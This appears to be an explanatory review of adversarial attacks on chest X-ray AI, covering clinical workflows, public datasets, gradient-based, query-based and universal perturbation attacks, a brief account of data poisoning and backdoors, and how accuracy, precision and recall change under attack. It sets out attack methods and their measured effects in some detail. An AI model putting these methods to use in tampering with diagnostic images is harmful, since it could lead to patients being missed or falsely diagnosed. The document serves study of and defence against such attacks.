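# Adversarial attacks on AI that reads chest X-rays: methods, measured effects and clinical relevance

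## What does AI do with a chest X-ray, and what counts as an attack?

A chest X-ray is a flat grey-scale picture of the lungs, heart and ribs. It is quick and cheap, and doctors order it to look for pneumonia, tuberculosis, a collapsed lung, lung cancer and many other conditions. Akhter, Singh and Vatsa (2023), in *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, put the number taken worldwide at 2 billion a year. Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images, are in short supply in many countries, and hospitals have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the reading.

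An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to its input that makes its answer wrong. In the best-known version, the attacker changes the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. A model that had correctly detected pneumonia then reports none in the altered image. Computer scientists described the effect in ordinary photographs in 2013, and others later reproduced it in medical images. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* (Siddiqi and Javaid, 2024), a review of 140 papers, still lists such attacks among the field's open problems.

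### From the X-ray machine to the report

In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes through the body from back to front. If the patient has to stay in bed, the beam passes from front to back, which makes the heart appear larger than it is. Akhter and colleagues add that a slight turn of the body can also make the heart look enlarged. X-ray images therefore vary a good deal before any software processes them.

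The X-ray machine saves the image as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which holds the pixels, the patient's details and the machine's settings. The file goes to the hospital's PACS, the system that stores images and sends them to doctors' screens. A copy goes to the AI software, which may run inside the hospital or on a supplier's servers.

The software then prepares the picture. An X-ray detector typically records a few thousand pixels on each side and several thousand shades of grey, but many research models take a square of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 shades, so the software shrinks the picture and rescales its brightness. Some systems also raise the contrast or cut away everything outside the lungs. This preparation matters for attacks because experimenters usually add their pixel changes to the small, prepared copy, while someone who tampered with the original file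 would need changes that survive the shrinking.

The AI's output depends on the product. In the hospitals that *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* covers, the AI tool adds an image that marks the suspicious region and names the findings, and it moves abnormal cases up the queue. A radiologist then reads the X-ray and writes the report.

Elsewhere, another doctor may act on the AI's result before a radiologist reads the X-ray. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore clinic that introduced the commercial product Lunit INSIGHT CXR in January 2025. The clinic's doctors see a heat map and a table of findings in their usual viewer. If the software rates an X-ray "normal", the doctor can act on that at once, and the radiologist's report follows by the next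 day. If the rating is "abnormal", the radiologist reports the same day. Doctors can override the triage in either case, a radiologist still reads every X-ray, and the clinic can recall a patient. Even so, a false "normal" is more serious than a false "abnormal" because it could send a sick patient home overnight, whereas a false "abnormal" mostly takes up a radiologist's time.

### Classifiers, triage tools and report drafters

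A *classifier* turns the picture into scores, one for each finding. The scores need not add up to 100%, because one patient can have several findings at once. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities as Support for Young Radiologists* (2026) describes Lunit's product, whose core is a convolutional neural network, a program that passes many small learned filters over an image and combines the results layer by layer. The last layer has ten outputs, among them pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid in the same place) and an enlarged heart. Each output is a likelihood in per cent. The developers built the product using 146,717 chest X-rays from a Seoul hospital. Lunit (2025) has since received European certification for a version with 12 findings, and TorchXRayVision, a free software library for researchers, offers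 classifiers with 18.

Someone then has to choose the score at which a finding counts as present. The Singapore team lowered its threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer sick patients. At that setting, the software caught 93.2% of abnormal X-rays in local testing and correctly passed 71.7% of normal ones. In practice, it rated 69.8% of 587 X-rays as abnormal over about ten weeks, and some doctors complained that it called too many abnormal. An attack on a classifier pushes a score across such a threshold. A lower threshold makes it somewhat harder for an attack to hide disease and somewhat easier for it to cause false alarms.

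A *triage tool* uses such scores to order the worklist so that a radiologist reads the worrying X-rays first. The same product can do both jobs under separate clearances. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared AZmed's AZchest for detecting lung nodules and, separately, for triage of pneumothorax and pleural effusion, according to AuntMinnie's *AZmed secures two FDA clearances for its AI chest x-ray software*.

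The LungIMPACT trial tested AI triage on 93,326 chest X-rays in five English hospital trusts. UCLH (2026), the London trust that led the trial, reported that the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. Triage did not significantly shorten the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis, which was 44 days with it and 46 without, because the delays came later, in scans and clinic appointments. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, advise against reordering the worklist for X-rays that UK family doctors request. An attack that only moved an X-ray down the queue might therefore do little harm in that setting. This reasoning does not apply in an emergency department, where a patient with a collapsed lung cannot wait 34 hours for a report.

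Classifiers and triage tools are now ordinary clinical products. MedTech Dive counts more than 1,400 AI devices that the FDA has authorised since 1995, most of them in radiology. In 2026 the agency cleared six new uses for Qure.ai's detection tool (Imaging Technology News, *Qure.ai's qXR-Detect nets six new indications cleared by the FDA*, 2026). It also cleared DeepHealth's detection tool, which runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

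A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text, which may be a single word or a whole draft report. Typically, one network converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model then uses those numbers and the user's question or instruction to produce the answer one word at a time. Some drafting tools vary this design. The Korean program KARA-CXR joins an anomaly classifier to a caption generator and was trained on material including 8.8 million reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*.

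Whether a hospital can buy a report drafter depends on where it is, and in the United States it cannot. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported in June that the FDA had authorised none of these tools, although radiology practices were already using some in studies with ethics-board approval. Two of them, from Cognita and Aidoc, had received "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with the agency but no permission to sell. A third company announced the same designation in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026), which states that the device is for investigational use only and that 16% of breakthrough devices have reached authorisation.

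South Korea went further in June 2026, when its regulator approved M4CXR, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of finding. According to Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety*, the maker's trial on past cases found that M4CXR's rate of wrong diagnoses was no worse than that of radiologists. By the end of August the company had supply contracts with two university hospitals, according to Money Today's *DeepNoid supplies chest X-ray AI 'M4CXR' to Hwasun Chonnam National University Hospital* (2026). In the European Union, a2z Radiology AI obtained certification in November for software that helps draft reports on CT scans, not chest X-rays.

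Approval does not imply professional consensus. For *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology's 2025 position statement, twenty specialists tried two earlier drafting programs on 60 X-rays. According to *AI-based report generation*, by the blogger jryoungw, they reached a favourable consensus on only two questions, both about health screening. They reached no favourable consensus for any other clinical setting, including emergency rooms and intensive care. None of the approvals above covers an assistant that answers a doctor's open questions about an X-ray, so experiments on question-answering models involve research systems or general chatbots, not licensed devices.

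### The public datasets and their labels

Most researchers cannot access hospital archives or the internal workings of commercial products, so they train and attack their own models on public datasets, four of which matter most.

| Dataset | Source of the X-rays | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | US National Institutes of Health | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | 14 findings, which software extracted from reports |
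| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | 14 categories, which software extracted from reports, with "uncertain" as a permitted value |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Spain | About 160,000 images, 67,000 patients | 174 findings; physicians labelled 27% of the reports and a neural network the rest |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 images, 227,835 examinations | The written reports themselves, plus labels that software extracted from them |

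Paying radiologists to label hundreds of thousands of images again would cost too much. The hospitals already had written reports, so the datasets' makers used software to extract labels from them. A simple version looks for a term such as "effusion" and checks the words around it, so that "no effusion" gives a negative label and "possible effusion" an uncertain one. The software sometimes misreads a sentence, and radiologists sometimes leave out a finding that the ward staff already know about. The resulting label errors carry over into any attack study that uses these labels. A model that scores well against them agrees with the software's reading of the reports, which is close to the patient's true condition but not identical to it.

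One X-ray can also have several labels. Suppose an image shows an effusion and an enlarged heart, and an attack removes only the effusion from the output. Researchers could reasonably count this as a success because the output is now wrong, or as half a failure because the enlarged heart is still reported, and they do not all use the same rule.

### What counts as an attack

Let *x* be the original image, *y* the correct answer and *f* the model. An *adversarial example* is an altered image *x′* = *x* + *δ* for which *f*(*x′*) is wrong although *y* is still correct. The last condition excludes convincing forgeries. If a forger paints a realistic tumour into an X-ray and the model detects a tumour, the model has read the altered image correctly, and the forgery would deceive a radiologist too.

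The *perturbation budget*, *ε*, limits how much the brightness of any pixel may change: |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*. Researchers often write it as a fraction of 255, the top of the usual brightness scale. With *ε* = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, so an attack may alter all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. Researchers use *ε* as a convenient stand-in for visibility, but a small *ε* does not guarantee that nobody will notice the changes.

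An *untargeted* attack tries to cause any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack tries to cause a particular one. For example, a targeted attack might push the pneumothorax score below the threshold while leaving every other score unchanged. Targeted attacks are usually harder, but they are closer to what a real attacker would want, since someone faking an insurance claim needs the model to report a specific disease.

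A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including the millions of numbers it acquired in training, and can calculate which pixel changes will do the most damage. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at most submit images and look at the results. *Grey-box* attacks fall between these, as when the attacker knows which public dataset the developers used and trains a substitute model on it. A VLM gives the attacker more to alter because it also takes text as input. A success rate is close to meaningless without its threat model, because 95% is much harder to achieve from outside than with full access to the model.

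### Poisoned training data and ordinary failure

The attacks defined so far alter the model's input at the time of use and leave the model itself unchanged. *Poisoning* happens earlier, when someone tampers with the model's training data. The resulting fault is in the model itself and can affect every later patient. In a *backdoor*, a common form of poisoning, the model behaves normally until an image contains a particular mark, so routine testing is unlikely to reveal the fault. When software extracts the training labels from chest X-ray reports, an attacker can also corrupt those labels by changing the wording of the reports, without altering the images.

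Models also fail without an attacker. One cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, such as X-rays from a new scanner, more bedside X-rays or an older group of patients. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from two US institutions and tested it at a third. Its AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, fell from 0.93 to 0.82.

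The mix of patients alone can lower a model's measured performance. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used earlier discharge summaries to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. Models did worse among patients for whom a finding was already likely, who are often the ones a doctor worries about. Performance also dropped when the researchers rebalanced the data so that a patient's history no longer correlated with the label. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined the submissions for cleared devices and found gaps in the testing, so these files offer limited reassurance.

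An attacker searches the permitted changes to an image for one that causes the model to make an error. This differs from distribution shift, where a new scanner, for example, changes images in ways that nobody chose for their effect on the model. Most of those changes do little, so good results at a new hospital are weak evidence that a model would withstand an attack.

An error caused by an attack can still look like an ordinary one. UCLH reported that the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of X-rays in the LungIMPACT trial, and that specialists carried out 28,000 reviews of the discrepancies. There was no known attack during the trial, so a radiologist who saw one more disagreement would have little reason to suspect tampering.

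## How do small pixel changes alter a classifier's diagnosis?

A change of one grey level in a single pixel is invisible and has almost no effect on a classifier's score. But an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, and an attacker can choose the changes so that their small effects all move the score in the same direction.

### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score *s*. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts this score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50%.

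Take a 224-by-224 image (50,176 pixels) with brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and suppose that the score for pneumonia is −1, a probability of 27%. An attacker who knows the weights raises the brightness by 1/255, one grey level, wherever the weight is positive and lowers it by the same amount wherever the weight is negative. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the score. Together they add

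50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97.

The score rises to 0.97 and the probability to 72%, so the classifier now reports pneumonia.

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by one grey level. Most of the effects then cancel out. The typical change in the score is √50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.009, and the probability stays at 27%. The attacker's changes are the same size but have 224 times the effect, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. To raise the probability to 50%, the attacker needs to change each pixel by about half a grey level. Random changes would typically have to be about 114 grey levels per pixel, which would ruin the image.

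Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if a linear classifier's weights have an average size of *m*, changing each of an image's *n* pixels by *ε* can move the score by as much as *εmn*. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train.

Researchers disagree about how far this explanation holds for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the argument as Goodfellow and colleagues put it. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the score of the attacker's chosen class changed almost linearly along the straight line from an original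 image to its attacked version (a correlation above 0.9). Both findings can be true if the line crosses many short linear pieces with similar slopes. The worked example therefore explains reasonably well why small changes accumulate, but it can't be used to predict how far a particular network's score will move.

### Attacks that use the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, so an attacker uses the *gradient*, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the network's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. The *loss*, *L*, measures this error and is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. During training, developers calculate how the loss depends on the network's weights and adjust the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the pixels so that the loss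 increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its components is positive or negative, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full budget *ε*. For a linear classifier, this is the worst change possible within that budget. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda by about one grey level per pixel, and a network that had correctly recognised the panda then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

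In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway through the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step *α* in the direction that increases the loss.
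4. If a pixel has moved outside the budget, return it to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 20 or 40 times.

With a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2, a pixel whose original value is 100 might start at a random value of 103, then move to 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection lowers it to 108. If a later gradient points the other way, the pixel moves back down. The *basic iterative method* (BIM) is nearly the same procedure without the random start.

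PGD became the standard test largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. For any one image, the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their images were handwritten digits and very small colour photographs, so applying the conjecture to chest X-rays is an extrapolation.

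FGSM and PGD fix the budget and then do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that makes the network choose a particular wrong class. Their attack minimises

‖*δ*‖ + *c* · *g*(*x* + *δ*),

where ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *g* falls to zero or below only when the target class has the highest score. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two goals, and the attacker searches for the smallest value at which the attack still works. The method is stronger than FGSM but takes more computation, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes. Carlini and Wagner designed it to test a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks succeeded on every image.

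When the changes are this small, saving the image can undo part of the attack, because the calculation treats brightness as continuous but an ordinary image file rounds it to whole grey levels. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes and, if rounding had made an attack fail, repaired it one pixel at a time. They observed that most earlier work had ignored rounding.

All of these methods need white-box access to calculate the gradient. An attacker without that access can run them on a substitute model and hope that the altered images also fool the target model.

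### Attacks that use only the model's answers

Query-based attacks are black-box attacks that need no substitute model. The attacker uses the model's answer to each altered image to choose the next alteration. If a product displays a percentage for each finding, the attacker can change a few pixels and see whether the number rises or falls. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes two query-based attacks. Square Attack doesn't use gradients and needs relatively few queries. HopSkipJump needs only the final decision, such as "normal" or "abnormal". It uses repeated halving to find a point where the decision flips, then uses further queries to estimate which way to move.

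A *one-pixel attack* is a query-based attack that may change only one pixel, but by any amount. A grey-scale image of 224 by 224 pixels allows about 12.8 million such changes, too many to try. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023) instead uses a search modelled on breeding, which starts with 100 random candidates, each a position and a brightness. In every round, the program makes new candidates by adding half the difference between two old ones to a third. It then compares each new candidate with an old one and keeps whichever moves the model's confidence further in the desired direction. The search stops after at most 100 rounds, or roughly 10,000 queries per image.

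The evidence on whether this works for X-rays conflicts. The 2023 study reports that most of the medical images it tested were vulnerable to pixel attacks. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) found that the one-pixel attack failed on all 200 of its test images, and suggested that a grey pixel offers less to change than a coloured one. In the linear example, turning one pixel from black to white moves the score by only 0.01, far too little to change the diagnosis. A one-pixel attack can succeed only if the network is extraordinarily sensitive to a single pixel, and there is no general reason to expect that of a chest X-ray classifier.

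### One pattern for every X-ray

The attacks described so far require a new calculation for each image. A *universal perturbation* is a single pattern that changes the model's answer on most images. To build one, the attacker starts with a blank pattern and, for each image in a collection, adds an FGSM change while keeping the pattern's total size within a limit. The attacker needs white-box access and a set of suitable images only while building the pattern. Afterwards, anyone can add it to a new X-ray without further calculation.

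Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested universal patterns on networks that sorted chest X-rays into pneumonia and normal. The network they studied most closely, Inception V3, correctly classified 97.6% of 540 test images before the attack. A universal pattern changed 81.7% of its answers, compared with 2.4% for a random pattern of equal size. When they limited the change in each pixel to about 10 grey levels, rather than limiting the pattern's overall size, the figures were 79.8% and 3.0%.

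The researchers also built patterns that pushed the networks towards a chosen answer on every X-ray. At half the size, these patterns made all seven networks tested give the chosen answer, "normal" or "pneumonia", for at least 92% of images, compared with roughly 50% without an attack.

The untargeted patterns changed only about half the answers of two older networks, VGG16 and VGG19, but still made them useless for diagnosis. Half the test images showed pneumonia and half did not, and the attacked networks gave nearly all of them the same answer. A more important limit for an attacker was that a pattern built on Inception V3 changed only about 10% of answers on networks of other designs, so someone who did not know which design a hospital's software used would have had little success with this method.

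### Does ordinary image noise do the same damage?

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked a chest X-ray classifier with a one-step method at *ε* = 0.021, which changes each pixel by up to about 5 grey levels. The classifier's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. They argue that JPEG compression, differences in scanner calibration and transmission faults change pixels by comparable amounts, and conclude that clinical AI may already be in its "adversarial danger zone" in routine use.

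The effect of small pixel changes depends on their direction as well as their size. In the linear example, changing every pixel by 0.021 in the direction that raises the score adds about 10.5 to it, which takes the predicted probability of pneumonia from 27% to almost 100%. Random changes of the same size typically move the score by 0.047, enough to raise the probability from 27% to 28%.

Measurements on real networks support this. Hirano and colleagues added random patterns of about 10 grey levels, nearly twice the limit Gabriel and Yusuf used, and changed between 2.2% and 7.4% of answers across their seven networks. Many of the affected images were probably already close to the decision threshold. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried random noise as an attack, using a program to search for the smallest amount that would change the network's answer. This reduced accuracy to between 14%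 and 48%, but most of the resulting images were visibly noisy.

JPEG errors and scanner differences do not change each pixel independently, because compression works on blocks of neighbouring pixels and a calibration error can brighten a whole region. Such patterns may align with a network's weights by chance. In the linear example with *ε* = 0.021, moving 55% of the pixels in the harmful direction and 45% in the other would be enough, because the 10% surplus would add about 1.05 to the score. Ordinary image processing could therefore be harmful, and the drop in performance that John Zech's group found at an unfamiliar hospital shows that ordinary differences between images matter.

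Gabriel and Yusuf did not count the classifier's errors on compressed X-rays or on X-rays from another scanner, so their paper doesn't show whether either change alters the diagnosis. For the comparison of sizes, they cite a paper on detecting network intrusions and a general survey. Their result is evidence about a white-box attacker, and a hospital can't use it to judge its JPEG settings.

### The founding experiments on chest X-rays

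*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) was among the first studies to attack chest X-ray classifiers. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested a wider range of ten attacks the same year. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) then measured how small the pixel changes could be. All three studies used images from NIH ChestX-ray14, while Hirano and colleagues used a smaller pneumonia dataset.

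| Study | Task and network | Attack | Accuracy before | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | Pneumothorax or no finding; ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps, *ε* = 0.02 | 94.9% | Accuracy 0% white-box, 15.1% by transfer |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Any disease or none; Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large | Five gradient attacks, including FGSM and PGD | 70–73% | Accuracy 0–1% white-box, 43–59% by transfer |
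| Ma and colleagues | Pneumothorax or no finding; ResNet-50 | FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, *ε* = 1/255 | 94.0% | Accuracy 1.9% with FGSM, 0% with the others |
| Hirano and colleagues | Pneumonia or normal; Inception V3 | One universal pattern, about 10 grey levels | 97.6% | 79.8% of answers changed |

A white-box attacker, who has the network's weights, could make these classifiers wrong on essentially every image. But some of the classifiers were not very good even before the attacks. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attacked networks that were right only 70–73% of the time. Ma and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.61, not far above chance, so its 94% accuracy was probably due in large part to the many X-rays without a pneumothorax.

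Finlayson and colleagues tested transfer by calculating their attack on a second ResNet-50 that they had trained independently for the same task. This setup favours the attacker, and accuracy fell to 15.1%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues transferred attacks between two different designs, and accuracy fell only to 43–59%. Of their 200 test images, 107 had no disease label, so a program that always answered "no disease" would have scored 53.5%. Transfer therefore reduced their networks to something like guessing, without giving the attacker control over the answer.

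Finlayson and colleagues also tested a visible attack, pasting a computed patch onto the X-ray. They optimised one patch over the whole training set, at many positions and angles, so that it would work on any image. Accuracy was 0% when they built the patch on the target network and 9.7% when they built it on the substitute. As a control, they pasted in a patch made from a real X-ray that the network classified with high confidence, and accuracy stayed at 92.1%. The drop in accuracy therefore came from the computed pattern, not from covering part of the chest.

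Ma and colleagues tested changes smaller than one grey level and found that PGD still reduced accuracy to 0.56% at *ε* = 0.3/255. The network's sensitivity is striking, but this result is less useful to a forger because saving the image with 256 shades of grey would round a change of 0.3 levels to zero. A DICOM file with several thousand shades could preserve the change, although the AI software might remove it when converting the image to fewer shades.

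Gabriel and Yusuf report that comparisons across architectures have found every conventionally trained model vulnerable, though newer designs such as ConvNeXt showed some resistance. Their own 2026 experiment tested DenseNet121, a design often used for chest X-rays, with 150 test images.

Apart from the patch, most of these attacks make only small changes to the image. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) justifies this focus by arguing that small, bounded changes keep the image realistic and are therefore a more feasible way to tamper with it than manipulations that may alter it unpredictably.

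### Are X-rays easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are easier to attack than photographs, and Gabriel and Yusuf were still repeating the claim in 2026, but the original comparison is weak. Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded by changing each pixel by less than one grey level, whereas they wrote that photographs often need changes of more than eight. They took the figure for photographs from another group's targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong label. Their own attacks were untargeted and only had to turn "pneumothorax" into "no finding" or the reverse.

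Other results for photographs are much more like those for X-rays. A change of one grey level made a network classify the panda photograph as a gibbon. In a targeted attack, Carlini and Wagner made a network assign photographs to a wrong class of their choice, out of 1,000 possible classes, by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is also a change of at most one grey level.

One-step attacks, however, suggest that X-ray classifiers are easier to fool than photograph classifiers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports FGSM error rates of 63–69% on photographs with budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels, while Ma and colleagues' X-ray classifier was wrong 98% of the time at a budget of 1/255. Yet Gabriel and Yusuf's X-ray classifier was still right on 62% of images at about 5 grey levels. X-ray classifiers evidently differ a great deal, and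 none of these studies attacked X-rays and photographs with the same method, goal and number of classes. Some X-ray classifiers may be easier to fool, but it is unproven that they are in general.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Ma and colleagues suggest that the fine texture of medical images makes a network sensitive to areas unrelated to the disease. They illustrate this with maps of a few images, but concede that photographs can have complex textures too.

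They put more weight on the size of the networks. ResNet-50 was built to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so it may have far more capacity than a yes-or-no question needs. In their plots, the loss rises much more steeply around X-rays than around photographs. But some of their own data count against this explanation. If it were right, a harder task should make the network more robust. When they added masses and nodules to make a four-way choice, however, accuracy under FGSM at *ε* = 0.3/255 was 3.0%, compared with 16.3% for the two-way choice. This is not decisive, because more classes also mean more ways to be wrong. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks trained to withstand attacks need more capacity than ordinary ones, so a smaller network is a doubtful remedy.

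Finlayson and colleagues note that hospitals take images in a standardised way. A pattern added to an X-ray therefore does not have to work from many angles and in changing light, as a sticker on a road sign does. This is an advantage over attacks on physical objects, but it does not explain why X-rays should need smaller pixel changes than digital photographs, which an attacker can also alter directly in the file.

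Their other suggestion has better experimental support. Most medical classifiers start from one of a few public networks already trained on photographs, a practice called *transfer learning*. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) tested whether an attacker with no medical images could exploit this. Using 100,000 ordinary photographs and the weights of the medical classifier, they built universal patterns that changed its diagnosis for about 50% of chest X-rays, mostly by making it classify them as normal. Patterns built from X-rays worked better.

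They then trained Inception V3 on the X-rays alone, without first training it on photographs. It was about as accurate as before, at 97.8%, and the patterns from photographs still affected it, but less. Starting from a public network seems to account for part of the weakness. This also means that keeping the training X-rays secret does not protect a classifier whose weights have leaked.

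## What do accuracy, precision, recall and F1 show under attack?

Most of the results above are given as accuracy, the share of images a classifier gets right. Accuracy counts a missed collapsed lung the same as a false alarm over a healthy one, so two attacks that lower it by the same amount can have very different consequences for patients. Other measures distinguish between these kinds of error.

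### Counting the errors in one experiment

Gabriel and Yusuf took a network trained on photographs and trained it further on 600 chest X-rays to distinguish between COVID-19, non-COVID pneumonia and normal. They tested it on 150 images, 50 from each class. The accuracies given earlier, 89.3% before the one-step attack at *ε* = 0.021 and 62.0% after it, correspond to 134 and 93 correct answers. A second table, which compares defences, gives 61.3% after the attack, or one fewer correct answer. The class-by-class results match the 61.3% figure.

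A *confusion matrix* for one class sorts the images into four groups and counts each group. Here is the matrix for non-COVID pneumonia. The counts for clean images are derived from the published precision and recall, which only one set of whole numbers fits.

| Group | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): non-COVID pneumonia, labelled as such | 45 | 35 |
| False negatives (FN): non-COVID pneumonia, labelled as something else | 5 | 15 |
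| False positives (FP): another class, labelled as non-COVID pneumonia | 8 | 37 |
| True negatives (TN): another class, not labelled as non-COVID pneumonia | 92 | 63 |

The usual measures are different ways of combining these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of positive results that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 85% | 49% |
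| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of diseased cases found | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | Share of other cases correctly left unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 92% | 63% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | (TP + TN) / all | 91% | 65% |

Accuracy is slightly higher here than in the three-way test because mistaking COVID-19 for normal does not count as an error when the only question is whether an X-ray shows non-COVID pneumonia.

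Recall fell by 20 points and precision by 36. The attacked network gave this diagnosis to 72 X-rays, up from 53, and 37 of the 72 were wrong (13 showed COVID-19 and 24 were normal). The network still found most cases, but about half of its positive results were now false, which recall does not measure.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but its value is hard to interpret. A program that labelled all 150 X-rays as non-COVID pneumonia would score 0.50, not far below the attacked network's 0.57. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. If that is "anything other than non-COVID pneumonia", the same attacked results give 0.71. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their criteria. The first is that a measure should, on average,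 be at its best when a model's probabilities are correct. The second is that it should either leave out the consequences of errors entirely or account for them properly.

### What 150 images can establish

A different set of 150 X-rays would have given somewhat different figures. Gabriel and Yusuf express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval of 54.2% to 69.8% for accuracy under attack. They give no interval for accuracy on the unaltered X-rays, but the Wilson formula, which they name as their method, gives about 83% to 93%. The two intervals are far apart and both tests used the same X-rays, so an unlucky choice of images cannot explain the drop.

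Smaller differences are much less certain. Accuracy was slightly higher at the next larger budget, *ε* = 0.043, than at 0.021, but the difference between that 64.0% and the earlier figure is only three images. A single large step can overshoot, as the previous section explained, but three images are too few to show that it did. Gabriel and Yusuf stress that recall fell most for normal X-rays, by 36 points, compared with 28 for COVID-19 and 20 for non-COVID pneumonia. With only 50 images in each class, a measured recall of 70% is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 56% to 81%, so that ranking could easily change in a larger test.

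André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated test sets of different sizes for 19 models on 12 classification tasks. To measure balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, a study typically needed about 250 images for a confidence interval 10 points wide and about 1,000 for one 5 points wide. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), more than half of the papers at MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, reported no measure of uncertainty for their results.

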